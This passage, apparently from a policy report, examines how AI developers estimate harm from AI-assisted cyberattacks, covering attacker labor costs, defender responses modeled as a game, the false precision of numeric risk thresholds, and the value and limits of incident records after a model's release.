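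When an attack still needs people, the remaining human work may affect its cost more than the price of tokens does. An expert paid $500,000 a year for 250 working days costs $2,000 a day, so ten days of work cost $20,000. If a model takes over eight of those days for $100 in tokens, the attack costs $4,100, and a test that measured only tokens would miss the $4,000 paid for the expert's other two days.

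Defenders' gains are harder to include because defenders change their plans when attacks become cheaper. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this as a game in which a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how much effort to make. The defender can spend money on discovering problems or on responding to them faster. When the attacker's effort was cheapest, the best plan put all the extra money into responding 2.4 times as fast. This plan reduced the system's expected time compromised by 62% and the defender's total cost by 38%, compared with a defender who could invest only in discovery. When attacks were expensive enough, the existing defenses deterred them and extra spending was wasted.

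The game uses invented values, so the percentages don't apply to any real company. But they show how an estimate can exaggerate the harm from cheaper attacks if it assumes defenses stay the same. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be reasonable for the first few months after a model's release, but it becomes less reasonable over time.

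None of the methods specifies how far an attacker's costs must fall before a new assessment is required. Google comes closest in its Gemini 3 Pro report, which lists efficiency among the things the company measures when deciding whether a later version of a model needs another risk assessment. The report gives no figure, and efficiency could mean speed, price or computing power.

### False precision

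The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably because future risks are complex and uncertain. Such a threshold might forbid a model that adds more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. The Forum acknowledges that this would measure danger more directly than a capability threshold does. But an estimate of $900 million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a precise figure may make a company overconfident.

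There is good evidence for this concern. One of Murray and colleagues' nine experts gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for easy and difficult tasks. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, and some did, but others hardly adjusted theirs.

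Inputs from tests can be just as unreliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its main estimate of how often AI-enabled attacks succeed on tests in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. It uses the later result of six completed attacks in ten attempts instead of the earlier three. Halving the success rate would halve the added harm, and ten attempts are too few to show which result is closer to the true rate.

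Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things, but if one expects ten attacks a year and the other expects 25, they know what to argue about. Murray and colleagues also point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop reliable ways of estimating risk. For now, they see their results as most useful for comparing risks and deciding which to address first.

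Comparisons are safer because some errors cancel out. If there are 400 ransomware gangs instead of the 200 in the earlier example, expected harm doubles both with and without AI, and the rise is still 1.8-fold. An error about the effect of AI does not cancel out, so if gangs still make ten attempts a year with AI, the rise is only 1.2-fold.

Thresholds without numbers are uncertain too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many companies' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help, which leaves each developer to decide what those words mean. It also considers it an open question how to count a little help given to a great many novices. Numbers are particularly useful for that question. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a reviewer might reasonably call the help insignificant. But if 10,000 novices each make one attempt, the expected number of successful attacks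 rises from 100 to 200.

Google takes a middle position. It calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons highly uncertain, but uses them to judge roughly how large a risk is and to set priorities. It doesn't estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, because the dangers are too new and abstract and have no historical data. By that standard, cyberattacks are better suited to numerical estimates than most of the risks in the companies' safety frameworks, because cyberattacks happen every day.

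### Tracking incidents after release

Records of real attacks can correct estimates made before a model's release. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations as a Mandatory Cybersecurity Reporting Regime* (2026) points out that tests with simulated attacks are only as good as the simulations are realistic. It also questions whether bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, measure what a flaw is worth. A company might pay $1,000 for a flaw that would earn a criminal $100,000, or the reverse.

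Incident records are most useful for factors that tests can't measure. For example, a count of attacks per ransomware group before and after a model's release would be evidence of whether groups use their spare time for more attacks. Records can also reveal uses that nobody thought to test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends continually updating assumptions about attackers with new incident reports, because criminals keep finding unexpected ways to use AI.

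But many attacks never appear in the records, because victims don't detect them or keep quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers rarely publicize their failures, so a success rate calculated from the records would be too high. A company can watch for misuse of models on its own servers, but not of models that people have downloaded. A rise in attacks after a model's release may also have other causes, since reported crime losses were already growing before ChatGPT.

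Incident records also arrive late. If a price cut doubles the number of attacks in January and the reports take six months to collect, the developer learns about it in July. A test before release can give an earlier warning if someone reruns it when the price changes.
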